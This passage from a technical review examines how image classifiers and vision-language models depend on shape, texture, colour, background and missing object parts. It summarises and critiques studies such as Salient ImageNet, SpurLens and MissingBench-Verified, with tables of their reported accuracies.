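For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues assembled 50 photographs for each of the same 16 categories. They shuffled a 3 × 3 grid to test global shape, the overall arrangement of an object. To test local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid with tiles about 37 pixels wide, which also disrupts global shape. They used the bilateral filter to suppress texture and greyscale to remove colour.

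Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The participant then chose a category name from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The earlier study used icons instead of names. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability.

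| | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Retained: global shape suppressed | Retained: local shape suppressed | Retained: texture suppressed | Retained: colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 95% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 93% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94% | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
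| ViT | 93% | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 94% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when small tiles were shuffled than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. After a modern training recipe, with longer training and more varied alterations of the training images, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was suppressed. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did slightly better still. But modern training doesn't always help this much. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks, retained only 24% and 22% of their accuracy.

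Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring rule. If a network shown a dog gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 and every other category less, it has picked the right category, but the rule counts this as an error. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-scoring category instead, ConvNeXtV2 retained 75% under local-shape suppression, almost the same as people. The ResNet50 with basic training rose only to 36%, so most of its loss came from choosing the wrong category.

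The tiles still contain much information about the category. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, modified ResNet50s whose units each respond only to a small square of the picture. With squares of 33 pixels, slightly narrower than the tiles, a BagNet had the correct label in its top five guesses for 86% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet50. Small patches are therefore often enough to recognise a category, at least for a network that has had to learn from them alone. This makes the ordinary ResNet50's failure on shuffled tiles better evidence of how it uses the information in a picture than of what information the picture contains.

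CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. Of the networks tested, its retained accuracy was closest to people's under both kinds of shape suppression and under texture suppression. On greyscale pictures, only EfficientNet came closer, by a small margin. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language makes a network rely more on meaning and less on surface detail. But CLIP was the only vision-language model they tested, and it learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so the amount of data could also be responsible. DeiT and Swin, two transformers trained on ordinary labels, retained 73% and 71% of their accuracy when local shape was suppressed, not far below CLIP's 76%. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in CLIP-type models and in DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions.

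### Necessary and sufficient cues

Suppressing a cue mainly tests whether networks need it to recognise a category. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, which comes closer to testing whether the remaining one is enough for recognition. Networks retained the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether shape or texture alone is enough for recognition, using separate images of outlines and surfaces. The ordinary ResNet50 did about equally well on both, scoring 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, and they agree with Burgert and colleagues that it doesn't depend strongly on texture. The similar scores partly reflect their choice of categories. The outlines came from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the surfaces from ten with distinctive textures,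 such as strawberries and cheetahs. The scores therefore show that the network can recognise some things by shape and others by texture, but not that it could recognise a cheetah equally well by either.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test. When they applied it to networks that other researchers had trained to use shape, it did not show the expected shift towards shape. This counts against the test only if the training worked as intended, though the networks did become better at recognising outlines on Kim and colleagues' own measure.

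Results from the three kinds of test can differ without contradicting one another. A ResNet50 can classify an image by its texture when texture conflicts with shape, keep most of its accuracy when texture is weakened, and recognise a strawberry from its surface alone.

### Medical and satellite images

The importance of each cue also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on five sets of medical images and five of aerial and satellite images, and compared them with networks for everyday photographs. The data sets had different numbers of categories, so the researchers rescaled the accuracy retained after suppression, with 0 equal to guessing and 1 equal to accuracy on unaltered pictures.

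Suppressing shape hurt networks for everyday photographs the most. Removing colour caused a large drop for most of the medical sets, which is unsurprising because colour matters in diagnosing skin conditions and reading stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. The satellite networks depended more on texture than the everyday or medical ones, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Satellite networks first trained on ImageNet were more sensitive to the loss of shape and less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends on both the categories and its earlier training.

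A ResNet50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but it relied unusually little on local shape for some, including zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls. At least for zebras, a typical feature is itself a texture, which the tiles preserve.

### Pictures chosen for confidence

For most categories in their set of 800 photographs, Burgert and colleagues chose the ones that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. There were too few of these for airplanes, knives and ovens, so they added others by hand. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

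Testing only pictures that a network already classifies confidently makes sense for studying how removal changes a correct answer, but it limits what the test can show about typical features. Such pictures probably show many of the features the network associates with the category, so they can lose one and still have plenty left. In the invented bird classifier, hiding the feathers of a robin that flies and sings leaves a probability of 0.90 for "bird", while hiding those of a silent penguin lowers it from 0.56 to 0.01. A test using only robins would miss this drop and suggest that the network still recognises birds without their feathers.

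In Burgert and colleagues' analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the ResNet50 retained an average of 62% under texture suppression, compared with 80% in the main experiment, and 24% under local-shape suppression, compared with 28%. The selection of pictures may explain only part of the difference, because the categories are also narrower and the network must tell one breed of dog from another. Still, 80% is probably too high an estimate for less typical pictures.

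A network may assign high confidence to a picture of a dog because of the grass behind it, so pictures selected for high confidence may not show what people would call a typical dog. To test typicality directly, researchers would need to have people rate the pictures for typicality first, then compare the network's retained accuracy on high-rated and low-rated pictures.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar picture

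Suppressing any feature of an image removes information, but it also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and either change could cause an error. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test partly to avoid this problem.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a classifier that assigned a probability of 0.83 to "freight car" for a photograph of one. The probability fell to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches instead covered only the background. Some of this second drop may reflect the loss of useful surroundings, but since the whole car was still visible, the patches themselves probably misled the classifier.

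Burgert and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the damage from shuffling comes from the artificial edges between tiles. They copied the lines along the tile borders from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving everything else in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the ResNet50 with basic training retained 54% of its score with the lines alone and 7% after real shuffling. They conclude that the edges do not explain the effect, and for this network most of the evidence supports them. But the ResNet50 with modern training retained 55% with the lines and 34% after shuffling, so the lines alone caused a loss of 45 percentage points, compared with 66 for shuffling. For ConvNeXtV2, the losses were 9 and 65 points. The lines also cover about 12% of the picture and interrupt contours, so they do more than make it look strange. Even so, the two modern networks scored nearly the same on shuffled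 pictures, apparently for different reasons.

### Retraining after removal

To make altered pictures familiar to a network, Hooker and colleagues remove the same kind of information from the training and test pictures, then train a new network from scratch, a method they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). If the new network still does badly, unfamiliarity with the altered pictures is unlikely to be the cause.

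Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on a painted version of ImageNet. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs had the correct label among its top five for only 16% of the painted pictures, while one trained on the painted pictures did so for 79%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had therefore survived the repainting, although the first network could not use it. Retraining helped little for BagNets restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. They scored 70% on ordinary photographs but only 10% on painted ones even after training on them, which suggests that the painting had removed the information in such small patches.

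But retraining measures whether the remaining information is enough for some network to learn the category, not whether the original network relied on what was removed. In the earlier example of pictures that paired digits with vehicles, the original network used only the digits. If researchers covered the digits and retrained, the new network could learn the vehicles and lose little accuracy, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the digits had been unimportant.

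Removal can also leave clues for the new network to learn. If researchers paint a bird grey along its exact outline, the grey patch has the shape of a bird.

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoid artificial edges by rearranging features inside the network instead of tiles in the picture. They trained a base network whose units each respond to a patch of the picture, from 11 to 227 pixels wide. They then froze it and trained a second network on its output, with the features either in their original places or in a fixed scrambled order. With the features in place, the second network was more accurate than the base network, and for sketches the improvement was large when the patches were small. Scrambling the features reduced the improvement for sketches and eliminated it for photographs. Convolutional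 networks can therefore learn to use the arrangement of an object's features, but how much this helps depends on the data.

When Farahat and colleagues scrambled the features only during testing, accuracy fell sharply for sketches but only slightly for a set of animal photographs. Scrambled features would be unfamiliar to a second network trained on orderly ones, so this version has the original problem again. The fixed scrambled order used in training separates features that used to be neighbours, which makes their arrangement harder for small filters to use. However, it doesn't destroy the information about arrangement, since the scrambling could in principle be undone.

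### Measuring missingness bias

Another approach is to keep the original network and measure the effect of the covering itself. Blanked-out regions push a network's answers towards particular categories instead of only making it less certain, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. Researchers can detect it by blanking out parts of the picture that should not matter and checking whether the label changes, and to what. Burgert and colleagues' grid lines are a similar control.

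Vision transformers, such as ViT, process an image as a list of patches, so researchers can omit some patches instead of painting over them. This comes closer to hiding a feature without showing that it is absent, but it works only for features in particular places. Texture and colour are usually spread over many patches, so omitting patches cannot remove an animal's colour while keeping its shape.

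One cannot correct a result by simply subtracting the average bias from the drop in accuracy, because the bias can vary with the network and with the colour, size and position of the covering. Knowing the size of the bias is mainly useful as a warning. If blanking out irrelevant regions lowers accuracy nearly as much as blanking out a tiger's stripes, the experiment provides little evidence about the stripes.

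### Filling the gap with a generative model

Agarwal and Nguyen propose filling removed parts of an image with plausible content from an inpainter, a generative model trained to complete photographs with missing regions. To compare it with simpler methods, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and used a classifier to identify the kind of bird.

| Bird region | Classifier's accuracy | Retained accuracy |
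|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 92.3% | 100% |
| Blurred | 26.4% | 29% |
| Grey | 13.3% | 14% |
| Inpainted | 8.9% | 10% |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 5% |

They take the low accuracy after inpainting as evidence that it removes the bird's features more completely than blurring or a grey fill. But a bird-shaped patch of noise still shows the bird's outline, which inpainting removes, and accuracy was only half as high with noise as with inpainting. The extra errors probably come from the strangeness of the noise, so a low score alone is poor evidence that a method has removed information cleanly.

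The 26.4% accuracy that remained after blurring also matters for tests of texture, because blurring weakens the information in a picture but leaves a good deal of it. When Agarwal and Nguyen strongly blurred the whole of an ordinary photograph, the classifier still gave the correct category an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 categories.

An inpainter can also fail. The one Agarwal and Nguyen used could replace a bird with convincing background, but when they kept the bird and replaced its surroundings, the model added feathers and beaks around it. Even a convincing result gives the classifier evidence that the feature is absent, since the image is a complete scene with, say, a branch where the bird had been.

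Typical features are harder to remove by inpainting, because an inpainter fills a gap with whatever usually goes there. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed a square from the middle of the freight car, the model filled it with more freight car. If a researcher cut the stripes out of a tiger's flank, a good inpainter would probably paint them back. To produce a tiger without stripes, it would have to generate an animal that almost never appears in its training photographs, and the resulting picture might also be unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

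## Separating the object from its usual surroundings

Photographs of ducks usually show water too. Blurring such a picture or turning it grey alters both, so researchers cannot tell from the result which one a classifier depends on. They can find out by altering only the duck or only the water. Doing this for hundreds of categories requires knowing which surroundings matter and where they appear in each picture.

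Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, developed a way to separate objects from their usual surroundings with little human labour. They distinguish core features, which are part of the object, from spurious features, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. They started from features a network had already learned instead of guessing which ones might matter.

### How Salient ImageNet sorts features

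The network was a ResNet50 trained to resist small alterations designed to fool it, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units. For each category, Singla and Feizi kept the five units that contributed most to the category's score on average, a ranking much like the one Fel and colleagues later used. They calculated a unit's average contribution by averaging its activation over the pictures that the network assigned to the category, then multiplying by the weight connecting the unit to the score.

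For each unit, five paid workers then judged whether it responded to part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided whether the feature was core or spurious. The workers saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the pictures altered to activate the unit even more strongly. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things at once, such as a cougar and some wires.

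Singla and Feizi did this for five units in each of 232 ImageNet categories, which gave 1,160 pairs of a category and a unit. The workers judged 1,000 of them core and 160 spurious. At least one unit was spurious in 93 categories, and all five were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts.

The last step turns activations into masks. A unit's value is the average of a coarse grid of activations, one for each position in the picture. Enlarging this grid to the size of the picture and rescaling its values to between 0 and 1 gives a soft mask, with high values where the feature is. Singla and Feizi made masks this way, without hand-drawn outlines, for the 65 pictures in the category that activated the unit most. For each spurious feature, workers compared the pictures from this set that activated the unit most and least. They agreed that the masks marked the same thing throughout for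 152 of the 160 features.

Sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into many learned directions, could identify candidate features automatically, but someone would still have to decide which ones belong to the object rather than its surroundings.

### Core and spurious accuracy

To test a network, Singla and Feizi add random noise to the masked region. The altered picture is

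x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where x is the original picture, m is the mask, z is noise drawn separately for each pixel, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred noise to black patches, which are unfamiliar to the network and would hide the region completely. At σ = 0.25, people can still see what the picture shows.

Core accuracy is the network's accuracy when the noise covers the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy when the noise covers the core regions. A network that relies on the object should therefore have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

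Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet50 by adding noise to one feature at a time. In 34 of the 93 categories with a spurious feature, noise in some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 percentage points more than noise in some core feature did. They illustrate 15 of these categories. The following table shows the six with the largest gaps, followed by two others.

| Category | Points lost: noise on core feature | Points lost: noise on spurious feature | Points lost: core feature, with about as much total noise as the spurious one |
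|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 1.5 | 46.2 | 3.1 |
| Drake (male duck) | 4.6 | 46.2 | 16.9 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3.1 | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Titi (a monkey) | 1.5 | 38.5 | gained 12.3 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 0.0 | 36.9 | 7.7 |
| Sticking plaster | 6.2 | 43.1 | 6.2 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.0 | 27.7 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 24.6 | 60.0 |

The last column matters because the spurious masks usually cover more of the picture and so add more noise. Singla and Feizi therefore strengthened the noise on the core features until the total noise was about equal. They report similar trends, and noise on the spurious feature still reduced accuracy more in 11 of the 15 categories. The order reversed for three birds, the house finch, the coucal and the jacamar, and for the bulbul the two drops in accuracy differed by a single picture. The evidence that this network relied mainly on the surroundings is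 thus good for woks and drakes but weak for house finches.

Across all the categories tested, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. High accuracy on untouched pictures did not guarantee high accuracy with noise on the spurious regions. One network labelled every untouched picture of an ostrich or a triumphal arch correctly, but when that noise was very strong, it recognised about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.

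### Measurements across 42 networks

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the data set to all 1,000 ImageNet categories and more than a million pictures. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 category-unit pairs to be core and the other 630 spurious. The same feature can be core for one category and spurious for another. For example, a unit that apparently responds to mountains is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for skis and marmots.

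The new version also corrects two problems with the earlier measurements. Core and spurious accuracy had been measured on different pictures, and masks meant for the background often covered much of the object, so some of the drop in accuracy attributed to the background may have come from noise on the object. The new version uses the same pictures for both measures, enlarges the core mask slightly, and treats everything outside it as spurious.

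A network that tolerates noise well will score highly on both measures, whatever it relies on. To allow for this, Singla and colleagues define relative core sensitivity as

RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)),

where C is core accuracy, S is spurious accuracy and a is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For a ResNet50, C is 0.845 and S is 0.576, so a is 0.710 and the RCS is 0.269 / 0.579 = 0.46.

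They tested 42 networks, all from 2021 or earlier.

| Network | Accuracy, untouched | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

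The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, and Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. But Swin-S lost only half a percentage point of accuracy when noise covered the surroundings, whereas the ResNet50 lost nearly eight. When a is above one half, the RCS equals the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum, and these error rates include mistakes the network makes without any noise. Noise on the object lowers Swin-S's accuracy more than nine times as much as noise on the surroundings does, compared with about four and a half times for the ResNet50. The low average RCS for transformers is therefore weak evidence that they rely more on surroundings.

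For CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, noise on the object harmed performance only 2.2 times as much as noise on the surroundings. The comparison with the other networks is uneven, because all the test pictures come from ImageNet's training set. Most of the other networks had trained on that set, while CLIP had to match the pictures to category names without such training.

### Training a network to use the object

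Ordinary training rewards a correct label regardless of which pixels led to it. Singla and colleagues propose core risk minimization, which instead minimises the average error on pictures with noise added everywhere except on the core features. The network trains on x + z ⊙ (1 − c), where x is the picture, z is the noise and c is the core mask. When no core mask is available, c is 1 everywhere, so no noise is added and training proceeds as usual.

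They added the noise only to randomly chosen batches, because adding it to all of them lowered accuracy on untouched pictures. They also penalised the network according to how much its error would change if the pixels outside the object changed slightly. ResNet50s trained with both techniques reached an average core accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 52.0% after ordinary training. Spurious accuracy fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, and accuracy on untouched pictures stayed at about 75%.

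The fall in spurious accuracy suggests that the networks did more than learn to tolerate noise. But they were trained on pictures with noise only in the surroundings, so they may have learned to ignore any noisy region. That would raise core accuracy and lower spurious accuracy even if the networks still relied on clean backgrounds. A test with unaltered objects in unusual places would distinguish between these explanations.

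### When spurious features help

Singla and Feizi define a feature as spurious if it is not part of the object, so a matchstick's flame is spurious. In one photograph, most of the matchstick lay outside the frame, and the network recognised it by the flame. In another, the same network labelled a fireboat as an airship because of what looked like a cloudy sky.

Singla and colleagues then compared, without adding noise, the pictures that the network had correctly and wrongly assigned to each of the 324 categories with core and spurious features. In 84 categories, the wrongly assigned pictures activated the spurious features more and the core features less, which suggests that the surroundings caused the mistakes. In 17 categories the pattern was the opposite, so the spurious features helped to separate members from non-members. The other 223 showed neither pattern. Spurious features hurt more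 often than they helped, but removing all of them would probably make some categories harder to recognise.

The flame was needed to recognise the matchstick because little else was visible. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features are fully visible and determine the answer exactly. In a simplified version of their example, a model must predict y = 2a + 2b from the core features a and b. A spurious feature, s = a + 2b, adds no information to a and b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

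Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in some simple models. Without s, the model gives a weight of 2 to a and 0 to b, with a sum of squares of 4. With s, it can give a weight of 1 to both a and s, which lowers the sum of squares to 2.

| Test case: a = 1, b = 1 | Correct answer | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
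|---|---|---|---|
| s = a + 2b = 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| s = a − 2b = −1 | 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 |

The training example gives no information about the effect of b. In the first row, s depends on b in the same way as y does, so the model that uses s gets the right answer by luck. In the second row, s depends on b in the opposite way, so removing s improves the prediction. Whether removal helps therefore depends on how the spurious feature behaves in cases the training data did not cover. If those cases are common in one group of people and rare in another, the same removal can help one group and harm the other. Khani and Liang also show that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the data set is balanced, meaning that the spurious feature is statistically independent of the label.

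Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Suppose that a and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and y is again 2. The smallest weights that fit this example are 2/3 each. After removing one spurious feature and retraining, the other's weight rises to 1. Khani and Liang found a similar effect in networks trained to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, where removing hair colour made the networks less robust to earrings.

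These results are for models trained without the feature. Setting s to 0 in a model that had learned to use it would lower the prediction in the first row of the table from 4 to 1, which is worse than the 2 from a model that never had s.

### A category without its object

A network may also still recognise a category after the object has gone. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident in its original answer. In the basic version of their method, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced confidence least, then took the smallest set of the last remaining pixels that still kept the network confident. They call it overinterpretation when a network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a category.

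On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, neural networks could reach 99% confidence with fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. Carter and colleagues then kept only 5% of the pixels in each test picture. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full ones. Four people who classified a sample of such reduced pictures were right only 19% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

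On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence, and many of these pixels lay along the image's border. For a pizza, they showed mainly the plate's outline and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

These remnants are enough to produce the network's answer, but they may not be necessary for it. A network that can identify a pizza from the plate may still use the pizza when it is visible. The remnants also look very unlike ordinary photographs, and the method searches an enormous number of possible sets of pixels for one that works. Some remnants may therefore work only because of peculiarities of a single network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's remnants to a second ResNet18 trained on the same full pictures, the second network classified only 26%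 of them correctly.

They argue that the remnants nevertheless contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on remnants reached about 95% accuracy on remnants of the test pictures. But the original network had chosen the pixels using the whole picture and its own answer, so the choice may reveal the category. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the bottom for cars, a new network could tell them apart by position alone. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of each picture were right about half the time, which is far better than guessing but well short of 95%.

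### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tests multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each thing appears. The researchers ask the multimodal model whether it can see the object, and compare its answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. For each object, they report the surrounding thing that makes the largest difference.

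The table gives results for COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes. Recognition is how often the model reports an object that is in the photo. A false report is a report of an object that is absent.

| Model | Recognition with usual surroundings | Recognition without | False reports with usual surroundings | False reports without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
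| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

All five models recognised most objects without their usual surroundings, but all did worse. Picking the surrounding thing with the largest effect somewhat inflates the gaps in performance, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps were larger than those from a random baseline. The photographs may also differ in other ways, since a hydrant in a warehouse, for example, might be smaller or partly hidden. *Corner Cases* (2025) raises the related concern that remedies for spurious reliance are less certain to work when the object's size and position change.

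Qwen3.5, a small model from 2026, had a narrower recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO but a wider one on a set of ImageNet categories (13.8 points against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the gaps to rank models, and they tested none of the largest models. Telling a model which surroundings might mislead it did not close the gap. Simple classifiers fitted to the output of Qwen2-VL's image-processing part also showed the gap, so the language part is not the only source.

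Another experiment deleted the patches of each picture that contained the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of the COCO pictures where it had been in its usual surroundings, 15% of those where it had not, and 5.5% of completely black pictures. The surroundings therefore account for many of the false reports. But these rates are much higher than for real photographs without the object, probably partly because pictures with deleted patches are unfamiliar and the gap may reveal the object's outline.

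*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also discards patches, to find the ones that most affect a classifier's answer. In its ImageNet experiments, a transformer's reliance on core and spurious features depended strongly on how it was trained. In some categories, however, different models all relied on spurious features for many of the same pictures, which suggests that the data set is a common cause. *Corner Cases* cites earlier research in which the training data mattered more than the training method.

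### Parts that a member can lack

None of these methods separates an essential part of an object from a typical one. A tiger's stripes, for example, count as core although they are only typical. High core accuracy shows that a network can recognise tigers when noise covers the jungle, but the network might be using the stripes alone.

Singla and Feizi met this problem when they wrote instructions for their workers. They first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without limbs is still recognisable as a dog. Singla and Feizi changed the definition so that limbs would count as core. Their original wording was closer to the distinction between typical and essential features, and the workers applied it correctly, because limbs are typical of dogs but not essential to them.

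The masks also cannot cover features that have no particular place in the picture, such as a bird's ability to fly or its ancestry.

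## Familiar objects with parts missing

A dog that has lost a leg is still a dog, but most people who see it will notice the missing leg. The classifiers in earlier sections output only a category, so their answers could not show whether they had detected that a part was missing. With multimodal language models, also called vision-language models, researchers can ask about individual parts as well as the whole object.

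Whether a model recognises a three-legged dog in a picture is a separate question from whether it detects the missing leg. It may call the animal a dog without detecting that a leg is missing, and may then report four legs because dogs usually have four. Language models can also fall back on typical features when there is no picture, but here the picture contradicts the typical answer.

### Keeping the name

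A model that calls a three-legged dog a dog may have had three-legged dogs in its training data. To study names without this advantage, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (*Would you still call this Dax?*, 2026) taught models invented names for 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, thirty were hybrids, such as a lion with feathers, and thirty resembled nothing real. Even familiar objects got new names, such as "blomwich" for a chair.

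To compare models with people, the researchers showed a model one picture with its name, followed by an altered version of the same object. The model then rated how strongly it agreed that both pictures could have that name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs of pictures, with three people rating each pair.

One kind of alteration removed an object's parts one by one. A language model listed the parts, and an image generator erased another at each step. A golden retriever, for example, lost its paws and legs, ears, nose, eyes and tail, and finally its torso. The sequences could run to 20 steps, but on average nothing removable was left after about 16. Tür and colleagues write that they put the most significant parts last, but their published prompt asks for the most prominent parts first. The step number therefore shows roughly how many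 parts are gone, but not how important they were.

After one removal, the models' ratings were still around 6. By the tenth step, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. At the strongest steps, the models' ratings also fell to between 1 and 2. Changes of colour or background had almost no effect on most models' ratings. Overall, the models' ratings for the name rose and fell with people's but stayed high for longer as parts were removed.

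Some of this tolerance may only be a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, its most common rating was 3, and in 30% of cases it gave a 6. A high rating from this model is therefore weak evidence that it recognises the damaged object. The pictures were also imperfect. The researchers checked 100 editing steps of various kinds and judged 18 faulty.

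By the last step, people rated novel objects two points lower on average than familiar ones, whereas the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues connect this difference with psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. Experience could also explain it. People have seen many chairs, including broken ones, and know which parts a chair can lose. They can't tell from a single picture of a novel object which features are typical and which are essential, so it makes sense for them to be more cautious about extending its name.

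In another test, models saw the original picture with its new name among four similar-looking pictures, then completed a caption for the altered picture. They used the new names least for familiar objects, and GPT-4o mini in particular tended to use the ordinary word. A model that does not call a damaged chair a "blomwich" may therefore still recognise it as a chair. Whether a model "keeps the name" also depends partly on how researchers ask. The caption and rating tests agreed poorly for GPT-4o mini, with a rank correlation of 0.29, but the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.86.

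### Noticing the loss

A model may still give an object its usual name after a part is removed because it detects the loss but applies the name anyway, or because it fails to detect the loss. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested whether models detect missing parts. They took 118 pictures of familiar objects and erased one part from each, such as an airplane's engines. An image generator filled most of the gaps, and people checked the results and discarded unnatural ones. Ten models then classified the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

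The ten models reported the part 93% to 98% of the time in the original pictures, but reported its absence only 44% to 75% of the time in the edited ones. The table shows six of the models, including the lowest and highest scorers. Its last two columns show results after the researchers added a message from a simulated object detector that had not found the part.

| Model | Part reported, original pictures | Absence reported, edited pictures | Absence reported, detector message before the answer | Absence reported, detector message after a first answer |
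|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |

The high scores on the original pictures don't establish that the models saw the engines. A model that always answered "clearly visible" would score 100%, and the models could also have inferred the engines from the airplane. Models can answer many questions about ordinary scenes without seeing them. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures of ordinary scenes with noise, and models still answered more than 95% of the common-sense questions correctly on average.

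The models also made different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the missing part as hard to see in 40% of the edited pictures and clearly visible in 16%. Qwen 3.5 Flash almost never chose "hard to see" but called the missing part clearly visible in 52%. Both answers are wrong, but "hard to see" might reflect uncertainty about a part that the model expected and could not find.

Guo and colleagues call the missing parts essential, but under the definition used here they are only typical, since an airplane with its engines removed is still an airplane. A model that calls the edited picture an airplane is right about the category and mistaken only about the engines. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an object missing an essential feature still counts as a member of its category. It also doesn't measure whether models can name the object, because they were asked only whether the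 part was visible.

### Detectors, image tools and longer reasoning

The simulated detector was always right about the edited pictures, yet most models still reported the missing part as present in more than a quarter of them. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the error is deeply embedded. But the models could not know that the detector was reliable, and real detectors often miss things. OWLv2, which the researchers also tested, failed to find the part in 53% of the original pictures at its default setting, and correctly found nothing in 84% of the edited ones. If a model initially gives a 10% probability that the part is missing, a negative result from a detector like OWLv2 should raise this to only 15%, because such results are common even when the part is there.

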